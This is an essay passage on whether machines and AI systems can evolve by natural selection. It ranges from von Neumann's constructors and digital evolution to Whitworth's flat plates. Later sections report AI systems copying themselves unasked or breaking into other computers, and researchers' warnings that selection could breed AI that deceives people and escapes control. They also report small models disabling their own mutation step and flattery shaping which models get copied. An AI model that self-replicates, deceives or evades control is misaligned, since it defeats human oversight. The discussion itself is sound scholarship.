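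Rocha argues that the fault lies in the implementation, not in von Neumann's theory. In a cellular automaton, as in most computer code, the description has to specify every detail, so nearly any error is serious. Genes can leave much more to chemistry. They specify a chain of amino acids, which folds into a working protein without further instructions. The genetic code also has 64 three-letter words for only 20 amino acids, so some errors don't change the amino acid.

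In the discussion after his 1948 lecture, von Neumann showed how much redundancy can help. He imagined a machine that makes one error in every 10¹⁰ operations, working on a problem that takes 10¹². It would make about 100 errors and be useless. If three such machines compare results after every operation and continue with the majority's answer, the chance of a wrong result falls to about one in 33 million. A constructor protected this way from its own errors could work reliably while accidents kept changing the description of F, but the redundancy would not protect it from its neighbours.

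Langton hoped that simpler machines could evolve. *Self-Reproduction and Evolution in Cellular Automata* (2024) cites his suggestion that a large area full of reproducing colonies, with variation in part of their descriptions, would give natural selection all the raw material it needs.

### Where the added complexity comes from

Without accidents, E's descendants add almost nothing to its Kolmogorov complexity. Accidents do add complexity, as coin tosses would, and they explain why a new machine differs from its parent. But most random changes to an arm make the arm worse, so accidents alone don't explain why the new machine is better.

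The improvement comes from selection, which plays the role that the test signal plays in Ashby's machine. Nobody has to judge which arm is best. Suppose one machine in a thousand has a six-girder arm, and the longer arm reaches more parts, so these machines leave 10 per cent more copies than the others in each generation. They will outnumber the others after 73 generations and make up 99.9 per cent of the population after about twice as long. By Ashby's measure, picking one variant in a thousand is a selection of about 10 bits. This information about how far away the useful parts are came from the surroundings, not from the parent or its designer.

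Selection also lets improvements build on one another. Suppose two useful changes each turn up once in every million copies. Both will turn up together only once in a trillion copies. But if the first spreads through the population before the second appears, the second takes only about another million copies to appear. This works only if the first change is useful by itself, because selection removes a change that does harm until the second arrives.

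Von Neumann still designed D, as a defender of the designer-limit claim could point out, and D is the hardest part of his machine to design. But he designed it without knowing what F would become, and D can build an F that he could not have thought of.

However, selection does not always favour the more complicated machine. McMullin and colleagues point out that heritable variation makes it possible to get from simple machines to complex ones but does not guarantee it. If a simple machine does better than every variant that one accident can produce, evolution stops there.

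Evolution can also make machines simpler. Suppose a machine with an arm takes 110 hours to copy itself, and the same machine without the arm takes 100. After 1,100 hours, one machine with an arm will have become 1,024, and one without will have become 2,048. A mutation that deletes the arm will therefore spread unless the arm makes up for the lost time, for example by reaching parts that the simpler machines cannot.

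## Whether evolution requires life

If only living things can evolve by natural selection, then von Neumann's machines never could, because they are not alive. Biologists have worked out what natural selection requires, so anyone can check whether life is one of the requirements.

### Lewontin's conditions

The evolutionary geneticist Richard Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's theory to three conditions:

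1. The individuals in a population vary.
2. Different kinds of individual survive and reproduce at different rates.
3. These differences are heritable, so parents who leave more offspring tend to have offspring who also leave more.

Lewontin wrote that "any entities in nature that have variation, reproduction, and heritability may evolve". These conditions do not include life, cells or genes. He did not specify how offspring come to resemble their parents, and he counted cultural inheritance as one way. He also did not require a struggle over scarce resources. If two strains of bacteria grow in more broth than they can use, the one that divides faster still becomes more common.

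Suppose that a variant makes up 1 per cent of a population and, like the machines with the six-girder arm, leaves 10 per cent more copies per generation than the rest. It starts with 1 copy for every 99 of the others, and each generation multiplies that ratio by 1.1, so after t generations

share of the variant = 1.1ᵗ / (1.1ᵗ + 99)

The variant's share rises from about 1 per cent to 49.5 per cent after 48 generations and 51.9 per cent after 49, when it becomes the majority. After 100 generations it is 99.3 per cent. The calculation is the same for molecules, computer programs and rabbits, but it depends on heredity. If the variant's offspring were no more likely than other offspring to be of its kind, its share would stay at about 1 per cent however many offspring it left.

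Variation, heredity and differences in reproduction do not always change a population. In *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2007) offered two new formulations of these conditions, each for a different purpose. The debate is about when the conditions are enough to produce change, not about whether the individuals have to be alive.

### What a definition of life can settle

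In 1994, a panel of scientists convened by NASA suggested that life is a "self-sustaining chemical system capable of Darwinian evolution". *On the Free Energy That Drove Primordial Anabolism* credits the wording to the biochemist Gerald Joyce. Someone who claims that only living things can evolve might welcome this definition because it ties life closely to evolution.

But the definition makes the capacity to evolve a requirement for life, whereas the life-only claim needs life to be a requirement for evolution. Triangles must have straight sides, but other figures can have them too. The definition also requires a living thing to be chemical and self-sustaining, so something that evolves but lacks either property would not count as alive. The chemist Steven Benner explains in *Q&A* that "self-sustaining" means that a living thing does not need an intelligent keeper to feed it, not that it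 never eats. A population of programs evolving in a laboratory computer would meet neither requirement, so it would be evolving without being alive, which the life-only claim rules out.

The defender could drop the extra requirements and call anything that can evolve alive. The biologist Jack Szostak comes close to this when he equates the origin of life with the origin of Darwinian evolution. "Only living things evolve" is then true by definition. But the life-only argument also assumes that machines are not alive, and under this definition nobody can know that without first showing that machines do not evolve. The argument becomes circular because that is what it was supposed to prove.

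Benner acknowledges that the definition expresses a belief about what exists. He and the others who accept it think anything with the attributes of life would be chemical and would have arisen by Darwinian evolution, but he says they would revise the definition at once if they met a being that was neither. The definition therefore can't be evidence against evolving machines.

*How to Build a Biological Machine Using Engineering Materials and Methods* discusses a stricter proposal, that a living thing must also have an evolutionary history. Building a living thing from scratch would then be a contradiction. A bacterium assembled by chemists molecule by molecule would not be alive, even though it would divide, mutate and found an evolving population like any other. This definition would preserve the premise that machines are not alive, but it would require giving up the premise that only living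 things evolve.

Mules pose the opposite problem for the NASA definition because they are plainly alive but usually sterile. *Evolution, reproduction and definition of life* (Chodasewicz, 2013) defends the definition against this objection. *The essence of life* argues that the definition confuses living, which individuals do, with evolving, which only lineages do. If that is right, it is no objection to machine evolution that an individual machine never changes, since legs evolved over many generations of fish, not within any one fish.

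### Evolution in a test tube and in a computer

In 1967, the molecular biologist Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues made RNA evolve outside any cell. They mixed the RNA of Qβ, a virus that infects bacteria, with the enzyme that copies it and a supply of chemical building blocks. After a short time they moved a small sample into a fresh tube, and they did this 74 times. Molecules that copied faster were more numerous in each sample. The RNA no longer had to infect bacteria, so it could lose the genes for infection, and shorter molecules take less time to copy. By the last transfer, the RNA had lost 83 per cent of its length.

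Lewontin describes a later experiment by the same group with a drug that slows RNA copying. With the drug present, the original RNA took 4.1 minutes to double, while a resistant mutant took 2.0. Over an hour, the mutant would double 30 times and the original fewer than 15. If the ingredients did not run out, a mutant that began as one molecule in 42,000 would make up half the mixture by the end of that hour. Without the drug, both doubled every minute, so the mutation helped only when the drug was present.

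The molecule that evolved could neither feed itself nor make its own enzyme. A defender of the view that evolution requires life can point out that the enzyme came from an infected bacterium and that living experimenters kept refilling the tubes. But if evolution only needs life somewhere nearby, machines meet that condition as long as people build and power them.

Computer programs are further from life. In Avida, a system developed in the 1990s, short programs copy themselves into new memory, with occasional errors. A program that also performs useful calculations gets more running time, so it can make more copies (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, *Computational Life*, 2024).

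Richard Lenski and colleagues used Avida in 2003 to study how complex abilities evolve. They started 50 populations from a program that could copy itself but could not do any logic. They rewarded nine logical operations with extra running time. The largest reward was for the hardest operation, "equals", which compares two numbers digit by digit. The shortest program the researchers could write for it took 19 instructions. "Equals" evolved in 23 of the 50 populations. When they rewarded "equals" but not the simpler operations, it did not evolve in any of another 50 populations.

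Programs could reuse parts of the simpler operations to build more complex ones. In the lineage that Lenski and colleagues examined most closely, a harmful mutation came just before "equals" appeared, and "equals" did not work without it. A harmful change can therefore contribute to later progress if another change builds on it before selection removes it.

Lenski and colleagues chose the rewards, so Avida is more like a managed environment than a wild one. But they did not pick the parents or write the mutations. The programs copied themselves and passed their errors to their offspring, and those with more running time made more copies, which is enough to meet Lewontin's conditions.

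### Circuits and antennas

Engineers have also applied selection to hardware. In 1996, Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex wanted a circuit that could tell a tone of 1,000 cycles a second from one of 10,000. He used a chip whose connections depend on a string of binary digits, and he limited the circuit to a 10-by-10-cell corner controlled by 1,800 digits. He began with 50 random strings. A computer loaded each one onto the chip, measured how well the circuit distinguished the tones, and bred the next 50 from the better strings by recombining and mutating them.

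After a few thousand generations, the circuit separated the tones almost perfectly, although Thompson had given it no clock, the component engineers normally use to measure time. Most of the 100 cells were unnecessary, but the circuit worked less well when he disabled a few others that had no wired connection to the output. These cells apparently affected their neighbours through some physical property of the chip that a circuit diagram leaves out. The circuit also worked less well at other temperatures and on other parts of the chip.

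NASA engineers used a similar method to design an antenna for Space Technology 5, a mission of three small satellites launched in 2006. A program evolved the shape of a bent wire and scored each candidate in a simulation of radio waves. The result looks like an unfolded paper clip. In tests, a pair of the evolved antennas reached 93 per cent efficiency, compared with 38 per cent for a pair of the conventional design. When the planned orbit changed, the engineers evolved a new antenna and had a prototype within about a month.

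These circuits and antennas didn't copy themselves, and people decided what counted as better. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) makes the same point about bus timetables, which engineers also improve by selection even though timetables can't reproduce. So anyone who thinks natural selection requires self-copying can reject these cases as examples of it. They are stronger evidence against the claim that machines can't exceed their designers, because Thompson's circuit relied on physics he had not planned to use and could not fully explain.

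### Self-replicators that nobody wrote

People wrote the first program in both Avida and the older system Tierra. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues asked whether self-copying could begin without anyone programming it. They filled a computer's memory with 131,072 programs, each made of 64 random bytes. In each round, the computer joined programs in random pairs, ran each pair as a single program, and separated them again. Instructions and data shared the same space, so the programs could overwrite themselves and each other. The researchers did not reward any behavior.

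Programs that copied themselves took over the population within about 16,000 rounds in 40 per cent of 1,000 runs. In one run traced byte by byte, the first self-copier appeared in round 2,355, and a different family of copiers later displaced it.

To find out whether self-copying programs had been in the random mixture from the start, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues stopped 1,000 runs after 128 rounds. Self-copiers had taken over in only three. When the researchers planted a self-copier they had written, it took over within 128 rounds 22 per cent of the time. They concluded that self-copying programs arise mainly because programs modify themselves and one another.

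Some of the same researchers have since revised that explanation. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, built a detector that recognises a self-copier as soon as it appears, even if it never spreads. They had to test an average of 5 million interacting programs to find one, compared with 29 million completely random programs. But the number of random programs fell to 450,000 when they made about half of the bytes valid instructions, and to 94,000 when they also favoured a byte that helps to line up the original with the copy. Interaction is therefore not an especially good way to find self-copiers, but self-copiers need it to spread, because a program can only overwrite another program if they meet.

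The correction affects how the first copiers arise, but copiers that nobody wrote still spread through the population. It is fair to ask how much the designers supplied, because the programming language has instructions for copying a byte. In SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction, no self-copier appeared in billions of executions. The shortest one the researchers could write was 60 bytes long. A modified version of the language allowed a 25-byte self-copier, but none arose there either. In both versions, a self-copier spread quickly once the researchers planted it. Whether evolution can start therefore depends heavily on the rules of the world it starts in, and the same is presumably true of chemistry.

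### Kant's watch and the self-producing cell

A defender of the life-only claim can accept these results and still argue that organisms have something that copied programs lack. Immanuel Kant made an early case for this in the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790). One wheel in a watch can move another but cannot produce it. A watch does not make other watches, replace a missing part or repair itself. An organism does all of these things, and each of its parts exists by means of the others. Kant concluded that a machine has only the power to move, while an organism also has a power to form itself.

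Kant's description fits watches, but von Neumann's constructor is a machine that builds another of its own kind, so not all machines lack that ability. Self-repair does distinguish most organisms from most machines, but it is not one of Lewontin's conditions for evolution, and Spiegelman's RNA evolved without it. Kant also wrote almost seventy years before Darwin published his theory, and he meant his contrast to explain what an organism is, not what can evolve.

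In the 1970s, the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela made a similar idea more precise. They called it autopoiesis, from the Greek for self-making. An autopoietic system continually produces its own parts and boundary. A cell's reactions, for example, make the membrane that keeps them together. A car factory is not autopoietic, because it makes cars rather than its own parts. Someone who thinks evolution requires life could argue that selection needs individuals that maintain themselves in this way, and that a digital "organism" does not qualify because it is only a region of memory that the computer and its operators maintain.

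Viruses are a serious problem for this argument. A virus particle has no metabolism and relies on a cell to build its parts, so it is not autopoietic. Yet influenza evolves so quickly that manufacturers have to keep updating the vaccine. Either some non-living things evolve, then, or something can be alive without being autopoietic. Maturana and Varela also did not make the claim on which the argument depends. They treated reproduction and evolution as secondary, because a living thing has to exist before it can reproduce.

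Hintze thinks language models come close to autopoiesis because they already write code and training data for other language models. But he notes that they do not build their own boundary, and a model stored as a file on a company's server does nothing to keep itself there. By Maturana and Varela's standard, it seems safer to say that today's models are not alive.

### Uses that nobody can list

*How Organisms Come to Know the World* (2022) makes the most ambitious argument of this kind, which is about computation. Andrea Roli, Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman base it on affordances, the things that an object allows a particular creature to do. A screwdriver can turn a screw, open a tin of paint, wedge a door or scrape a window frame. Nobody can complete the list, because new situations bring new uses, and nobody can deduce the next use from the earlier ones. They argue that an algorithm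 can only work with the possibilities that its programmer has defined. They conclude that organisms, which find and use new affordances all the time, evolve in ways that no algorithm can reproduce.

Kauffman and Roli (2021) argued in *The World Is Not a Theorem* that affordances do not form a mathematical set, and that therefore no theory built on sets can deduce the future course of evolution. *Naturalizing relevance realization* similarly argues that no algorithm can completely capture how an organism picks out what matters to it.

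Natural selection keeps whatever happens to work, so it doesn't need anyone to list every use in advance, which may well be impossible. Kauffman and Roli themselves write of uses "seized by heritable variation and natural selection", quoted in *Informational Resilience in the Human Cognitive Ecology*. They are thinking of organisms there, but *Emergence of Organisms* gives an example with floor-sweeping robots. A robot hits an obstacle and gets a dent exactly where it fits the bumps in the floor near the charging sockets, so it now reaches the sockets sooner. If the dent came from a heritable change, selection would spread it, even though no programmer had listed it as a possibility.

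In one real case, Thompson's algorithm only shuffled 1,800 digits, but each string configured a physical chip, and the chip had properties nobody had listed. A program that acts on the physical world can take only the actions its designer defined, but the designer does not define all of their consequences.

The argument is stronger against a program that runs entirely inside a simulation. A simulated screwdriver can wedge a simulated door only if the programmer's rules for solid objects allow it. The rules may have consequences the programmer never thought of, as the rules of Go do, but physical properties the programmer left out can never prove useful. This may help explain the main disappointment of digital evolution.

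### Why digital evolution levels off

Life on Earth has kept producing new kinds of adaptation for more than three billion years, but digital evolution usually stops doing so. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) describes how Tierra's programs diversified into parasites and partners as they competed for memory and processor time. But they did not go on to produce a steady succession of new adaptations. In 1998, Mark Bedau, Emile Snyder and Norman Packard compared the fossil record with several digital worlds, using the same statistics on how many new features appeared and lasted. They found continuing growth in the fossil record but not in the digital worlds.

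One cause is that simple environments often favour simplicity. Spiegelman's RNA lost most of its genes once only copying mattered. Hintze saw something similar in a lineage of tiny language models selected to copy accurately using few resources. Over a few hundred steps, the resources needed per copy fell more than 20,000-fold, and the models lost their attention layer, which relates parts of a text to one another, because they didn't need it to recite one memorised text.

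Another cause is that designers usually fix the challenges in advance. Avida's programs had nine rewarded operations to discover, and a program that performed all nine had little left to gain except speed. In nature, each new species is a new opportunity or threat for others. POET, a system that Rui Wang and colleagues presented in 2019, imitates this by inventing obstacle courses for simulated walkers while the walkers learn. It produced and solved courses that the same learning method could not solve when applied to them directly, but its world contains only walkers and terrain.

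In a more recent experiment, *Digital Red Queen* (2026), Akarsh Kumar and colleagues had a language model write and improve programs that compete for control of a computer's memory. Each new program had to beat all of its predecessors. The programs became better overall, even against human-written opponents they had not faced before. But programs from separate runs also came to behave more alike, which looks more like convergence on a good all-round strategy than an endless supply of new ones.

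Researchers do not agree on how to recognise open-ended evolution. Edward Hughes and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed in 2024 that a system is open-ended for an observer if its products keep surprising the observer, who can also learn from them. A stream of coin tosses does not qualify because there is nothing to learn, and neither does a repeating pattern, because it soon stops being surprising. By this standard, a system may be open-ended in a narrow field such as Go, though that is still far from what life has done.

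A defender of the life-only claim can use Lenski's other long experiment to strengthen the contrast. Since 1988, twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* have grown in flasks of sugar solution, an environment about as simple as any in a computer. After 50,000 generations, their growth rate was still rising, and the curve that fitted it best had no upper limit. After about 31,000 generations, one population had also begun feeding on citrate, a chemical in the solution that *E. coli* normally cannot use when oxygen is present.

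However, a flask holds far more material for evolution to work on. Avida's populations in the 2003 experiment had 3,600 programs that began with 50 instructions each, or 180,000 instructions in total. A full flask contains about 500 million bacteria with 4.6 million letters of DNA each, more than 2 × 10¹⁵ letters, and those letters act through real chemistry. The difference might be due to size, chemistry, or perhaps something about being alive. Nobody has built a digital world large and rich enough to tell. The levelling off shows that nobody should count on getting a superhuman intelligence simply by leaving programs to evolve, but it does not show that the programs never evolved.

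### Whether AI systems are units of selection

Anyone who claims that AI systems evolve has to specify what gets copied, what varies and what determines the number of copies. Biologists often distinguish the thing that is copied from the thing that selection acts on directly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* calls these the replicator and the interactor. For a commercial language model, the replicator might be the parameter file, and the interactor might be the product built around it, which customers respond to.

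*Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that whole trained models and their lineages are the units that evolve. It compares training one model to the development of an individual, which is not natural selection. Developers copy, modify, release or abandon the finished models, and new models inherit data, designs or parameters from old ones. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) instead treats each running copy as an individual, so a popular model has a large population. Copies that earn money can pay for more copies. The paper puts the current pace at 25 to 120 AI generations per human generation, or roughly one every few months to a year.

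*Flawed in Nature, Perfect through Evolution* (2026) objects that heritable variation does not occur naturally in modern AI systems. This seems right for running copies of a model, because copies of the same file are identical. Lineages of models have plenty of variation, but engineers introduce most of it on purpose.

Hintze tested whether a language model could meet all three of Lewontin's conditions by itself. The models were tiny, with about 10,000 to 1.2 million parameters. Each had memorised its genome, a text that was also a program for training a new model on that same text. A sandboxed computer, which Hintze calls the box, prompted the model to output its genome and then ran the output. Any errors the model made in reproducing the text acted as mutations. As in von Neumann's design, the text was both followed as instructions and copied.

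In the first version, 14 or 15 of every 20 offspring were exact copies, and every mutation was fatal because it broke the program. So Hintze added comments, which are lines that the computer copies but does not run. In one mutant, the word "ever" in a comment became "evs.", and all 20 of its offspring inherited the error.

Hintze then gave each of 100 models that copied poorly a fixed amount of computation. Each model used part of it to train itself and the rest to produce offspring. Over 16 generations, the proportion of exact copies rose from 5.5 to 92 per cent, mainly because of two mutations that each deleted a line break and so disabled two settings. Accurate copying spread because inaccurate copies usually failed to work. In an earlier trial, he had chosen parents purely for how little computation they used to reproduce. A mutant that barely trained its offspring took 99 of the 100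 places, but its offspring could not reproduce, and the population died out in the next generation.

The models therefore evolved, although they depended on the box much as a virus depends on a cell, and another AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, had written the first genome. Hintze considers them alive in the Darwinian sense. If they are, the life-only argument's premise that machines are not alive is false. Anyone who disagrees has to accept that things that are not alive can evolve, which also refutes the argument.

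Evolving this way is much harder for large models. Hintze used the output of a 600-million-parameter model to train a new one. The new model learned to reproduce the genome almost perfectly, but after about two days on a high-end chip it had recovered only about a third of its parent's advantage over guessing on standard tests. Copying the parameters directly takes far less computation, but exact copies do not vary. When Hintze let small models copy their own parameters with random changes, most of the changes that had any visible effect broke the copying program. In 12 of 100 populations at the highest mutation rate, the models avoided this damage by commenting out the line that caused mutations, after which they copied themselves perfectly and stopped evolving.

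These results bear on a dispute in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. In April 2026, Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry warned there that AI systems capable of full Darwinian evolution may soon appear. They distinguish breeding, in which people control which systems reproduce, from an open ecosystem, in which nobody has that control. Breeders have usually made animals easier to control, but the three researchers expect selection for intelligence to make AI systems better at deceiving people and escaping control, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*. They add that imperfect control of reproduction favours whatever can evade it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria.

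The philosopher Maarten Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, answers that AI systems are thoroughly domesticated, because people set the tests and control reproduction at every stage. He agrees that systems which reproduced in the wild could be dangerous. In *The Selfish Machine*, he and Simon Friederich say so explicitly. But he denies that current models have interests of their own. A moth that mimics something dangerous leaves more offspring because of the deception, whereas nothing about a model's future copies depends on whether it deceives anyone, as Boudry argues in *What Does AI Want?*

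That last claim is too strong. If users prefer a model that flatters them, and its developers use those preferences to build the next model, flattery does affect what gets copied. But it does so through people's decisions, as Boudry's picture of domestication requires. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) describes a similar division, in which AI programs determine what their successors are like, while people decide which programs get computing power.

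Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without an explicit request, or broke into other computers to do so. They accept that evolution did not produce this behaviour but say that the behaviour makes uncontrolled evolution possible. Copying meets only some of Lewontin's conditions, and Hintze's frozen populations show that a lineage of perfect copies can't adapt by natural selection. Such a lineage could still spread and do damage, and it would start to evolve if its members made lasting changes to their copies.

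*Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) calls for a measurable standard that regulators can use to tell when an AI deployment has become able to evolve. Lewontin's conditions suggest measuring how much the copies differ, how many of the differences persist when the copies are copied, and whether the differences affect how many copies each version leaves.

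## How tools improve tools when people do the selecting

AI companies copy their models and choose which ones to develop further, as people have always done with tools. In the 1860s, Samuel Butler, an English sheep farmer in New Zealand who later became a novelist, argued that tools evolve even though they depend on people to copy and select them.

### Butler and the bumblebee

Butler first proposed the idea in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter published in June 1863 in The Press, a Christchurch newspaper. He traced the steamship back to the lever, and the watch back to the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century. He wrote that usefulness to people does for machines what natural selection does for plants and animals. He expected machines to rule the world eventually, with people repairing them and building new ones.

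*Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of such ideas, cites an earlier comparison in an 1860 review of Darwin by the American botanist Asa Gray. In Gray's example, owners alter their boats, keep the kinds that suit each purpose and let the others wear out, so one primitive boat gives rise to skiffs and sloops. But Gray wrote that boats would pass on these alterations if they could reproduce, which they can't.

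Butler took up that objection in his 1872 novel *Erewhon*. He argued that if one machine can systematically make another, then machines have a reproductive system. People have to start the process, but red clover also needs the bumblebee, and nobody concludes that clover has no reproductive system. (Red clover set very little seed in New Zealand until settlers imported bumblebees in 1885.) Butler answered the complaint that no thimble ever made a thimble by pointing out that every part of a steam engine has its own "breeders", so a complicated machine has many parents and resembles a city more than an animal. He conceded that the parallel would probably never be complete.

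Atmore (2014), in *Notes on the argument-structure of Samuel Butler's 'Book of the machines'*, calls *Erewhon* an exercise in irony and leaves open how seriously Butler meant it. The argument is worth testing either way, for example on ploughs. Smiths copy ploughs from drawings, habit, or an old plough. The copies vary, sometimes by accident and sometimes because a smith has an idea. Farmers buy the ploughs that work, and smiths make more of what sells. This process meets Lewontin's conditions for natural selection if copying by somebody else counts as reproduction.

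Clover shows that a thing can evolve while relying on another species. Bees even do some of the selecting, since the flowers they prefer leave more seed. But ploughs depend on people far more than clover depends on bees. A bee only carries pollen, and the seed contains what it takes to build a clover plant and grows without the bee's help. A drawing of a plough needs a smith to build the plough, and people hold much of the description as well as doing all of the building.

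The comparison fails in other ways too. A smith can copy a ploughshare that a farmer has bent to a better angle, but a blacksmith's children do not inherit the muscles he builds at work. Butler might not have minded this difference, because he came to believe that living things also inherit what their parents acquire, a view that Neill (2014) traces to the naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck. Toolmakers can also take a gear from a clock and use it in a mill, while a bat cannot take feathers from a bird. And toolmakers often change a design for a reason, whereas mutations happen without one.

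All this supports the more moderate version of the life-only argument, that tools improve only as far as people improve them. That would be a serious limit if people had to be better than the tool they were making, or at least understand why it was better.

### A surface flatter than the tools that made it

Engineers check whether a part is flat by holding it against a surface they already know to be flat, but the first flat surface had no such reference. According to *The testing of plane surfaces*, a Royal Society paper of 1912, the only way to originate a true plane is to make three at once. Weinhoffer (2017) explains in *The Whitworth Three Plates Method* that this takes no precision tools, only a hand scraper or some abrasive.

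The worker coats one metal plate with a thin film of colour and lays another on it. Joseph Whitworth, the Manchester engineer who presented his way of making flat plates to the British Association in 1840, suggested red ochre and oil for the colour, according to CircuitousRoot, a website on the history of machining. The colour rubs off wherever the plates touch. The worker scrapes a little metal from those high spots and tries again, until the colour spreads evenly and the two plates fit.

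Two plates can fit without being flat, because one may bulge where the other is hollow. Let *a*, *b* and *c* stand for how far the middle of each of three plates rises above its edges, with a negative number for a hollow. Two plates fit if the bulge in one fills the hollow in the other, so their numbers add up to zero. If all three fit one another in every pair, then

a + b = 0

b + c = 0

a + c = 0

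The first two equations give a = c. Putting that into the third gives 2a = 0, so a is zero, and b and c must be zero as well.

Suppose plate A bulges by 2 hundredths of a millimetre, and the worker fits B and C to it, so both are hollow by 2. When he puts B against C, they touch only at the edges and leave a gap of 4 in the middle. He scrapes the edges until the gap closes. If he takes equal amounts off the two plates, both end up flat, and he can then fit A to either of them. If he takes 3 off one and 1 off the other, he leaves a bulge of 1 and a hollow of 1, which is half the original error. Another cycle with equally uneven scraping halves the error again.

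CircuitousRoot calls the usual explanation, that if two plates are equal to a third then all three must be flat, an oversimplification. The worker has to turn one plate over to lay it on another, which swaps its left and right sides. A bulge in the middle stays there, but the high and low corners of a twisted plate trade places. If three square plates are each too high at the top right and bottom left corners and too low by the same amount at the other two, turning one over like a page puts its high corners on the low corners of the plate underneath. Twisted plates therefore fit when a − b = 0, not when a + b = 0, so three equally twisted plates fit together in every pair.

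Rotating the upper plate by a quarter turn solves this. High corners then meet high corners, the plate rocks, and the condition becomes a + b = 0 again. A half turn does not reveal the error because it only swaps the two high corners. Claudio HG, in *Help with Whitworth (three plates) method*, a question on a toolmakers' forum, points out that Whitworth's own paper mentions flipping the plates but not the quarter turn. Even a quarter turn can miss an error if four raised and four sunken sectors alternate around the centre, but a 45-degree turn exposes it.

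The finished plates are flatter than the scraper or any surface that was in the workshop beforehand. The accuracy comes from comparing the plates, because each one reveals errors in the others. Somebody who understood geometry devised the method, as a defender of the designer-limit claim can point out, but people with unsteady hands still used it to give a plate a flatness that neither they nor their tools had. According to the 1912 paper, the accuracy of the colouring process limits how flat the plates can become.

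### From flat plates to better lathes

Any of the three plates can now serve as the standard for other surfaces, including the slides of a lathe. A screw-cutting lathe turns a metal bar while a long screw, called the leadscrew, moves a cutting tool along it. A crooked slide makes the new screw thicker in some places than in others, and the lathe copies any unevenness in the leadscrew's thread into the new thread.

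Henry Maudslay, the London engineer who had employed Whitworth, built a screw-cutting lathe that became a model for later ones, though others had built such lathes before him. *A Full Plate*, a post on a motoring forum, dates his lathe to 1797 and mistakenly calls it the first. It also credits him with the first flat plates made in threes. In 1817, Richard Roberts, who had also worked for Maudslay, built a machine that planed metal flat, so workshops no longer had to make every flat surface by hand.

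Copying alone could never produce a screw better than the leadscrew, so engineers needed a way to remove the leadscrew's errors. One way is to use a very long nut. Maudslay made a five-foot screw with 50 threads to the inch and fitted it with a foot-long nut, which gripped 600 threads. The nut's position depends on the average of all 600, so a thread slightly too far forward makes little difference if others are slightly too far back. If the errors are independent, averaging over 600 threads reduces the typical error by a factor of √600, or about 24. A nut cannot remove an error that all the threads share, just as a vote could not remove the advisers' common misconception. To remove a shared error, the engineer has to measure the screw against something else and correct it.

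A lathe with such a nut can cut a better leadscrew than its own, and the engineer can put the new screw into the next lathe, making it more accurate than the first. Machine tools became steadily more accurate in this way, without any machine reproducing itself or engineers becoming more dexterous.

### A wheel that improved without being understood

Somebody understood why using three plates works. In 2019, Maxime Derex and three colleagues published an experiment testing whether people can improve a tool they do not understand.

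The experiment used a wheel that rolled down a sloping track about a metre long. Each of its four spokes carried a weight that could sit in any of 12 positions, giving 12⁴ = 20,736 arrangements. The wheel's speed depended on two things. It gained speed more easily if the weights were close to the axle. It also got a better start if the top weight, or the top and right weights, sat further out than the others, because this placed its centre of mass higher or further forward. The best wheel was a compromise, since moving a weight outwards for a better start also made the wheel harder to spin.

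Seventy French university students took part in the main version, in 14 chains of five. Each student had five attempts. Everyone except the first in a chain could see the previous student's last two arrangements and their speeds. Students earned money for their own wheels and for the next student's first two, which gave them a reason to pass on good designs. Afterwards, each student predicted which wheel in each of ten pairs would be faster, or that neither would be.

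The first students in the chains ended with wheels that averaged 123.6 metres an hour, and the fifth students' wheels averaged 145.7. The fastest possible wheel reached about 154, so the chains had closed roughly seven-tenths of the gap between the first students' average and the maximum. Yet the average test score was 4.60 out of ten for the first students and 4.47 for the fifth, compared with about 3.3 for guessing.

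A second group of 70 students could also write a theory, in up to 340 characters, for the next person in the chain. This made little difference to how quickly the wheels improved or how well the students understood them. Only 6 of the 56 students who inherited a theory received one that mentioned both factors. Another 15 inherited a theory that covered only one factor, keeping the weights close to the axle. This narrowed what they tried, and they mostly built compact, balanced wheels. They did better on the test questions about that factor and worse on the questions about the centre of mass.

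Olivier Morin, a researcher in Germany who was not involved in the experiment, praised it in Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*, but also pointed out that learners "do not tinker at random" and that the students had avoided changes that made both factors worse. Derex and his colleagues agree that sensible hunches sped up the search. So the students had some understanding, but it stayed about the same while the wheels improved.

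CNRS, the French national research organisation, draws a stronger conclusion, that copying leads to technologies no individual could have invented alone. The experiment does not test this, because it had no group in which one student made all 25 attempts, and a good physicist could calculate the best wheel. Real tools such as the kayak are better evidence. Small communities without books or laboratories developed it over many generations, and it involves far more interacting choices than four weights on a wheel. Anthropologists call this process cumulative culture. People keep what earlier generations found, add to it and pass on the result. An individual then inherits a tool they could not have invented, and may still improve it.

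### Circuits built from earlier circuits

The students adjusted a single design, but most new tools combine several older ones, as a radio transmitter does. Arthur and Polak (2004) simulated this with electronic logic in *The Evolution of Technology within a Simple Computer Model*. Their program usually began with one component, a NAND gate, which takes two binary digits and outputs 0 only if both are 1. At each step, it randomly wired together between 2 and 12 existing circuits and tested the result against a list of needs, such as comparing two numbers or adding them. If a new circuit came closer to meeting a need than any earlier one, or did the same job with fewer parts, the program kept it as a component for later circuits.

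Within 250,000 steps, the simulation produced circuits that could add two four-digit binary numbers or tell whether two such numbers were equal. When Arthur and Polak cut the list of needs to those that would help with addition, the simulation produced an eight-digit adder within 64,000 steps. There are more than 10^177,554 possible functions with the same number of inputs and outputs as that adder, so a random search would have had almost no chance of finding it.

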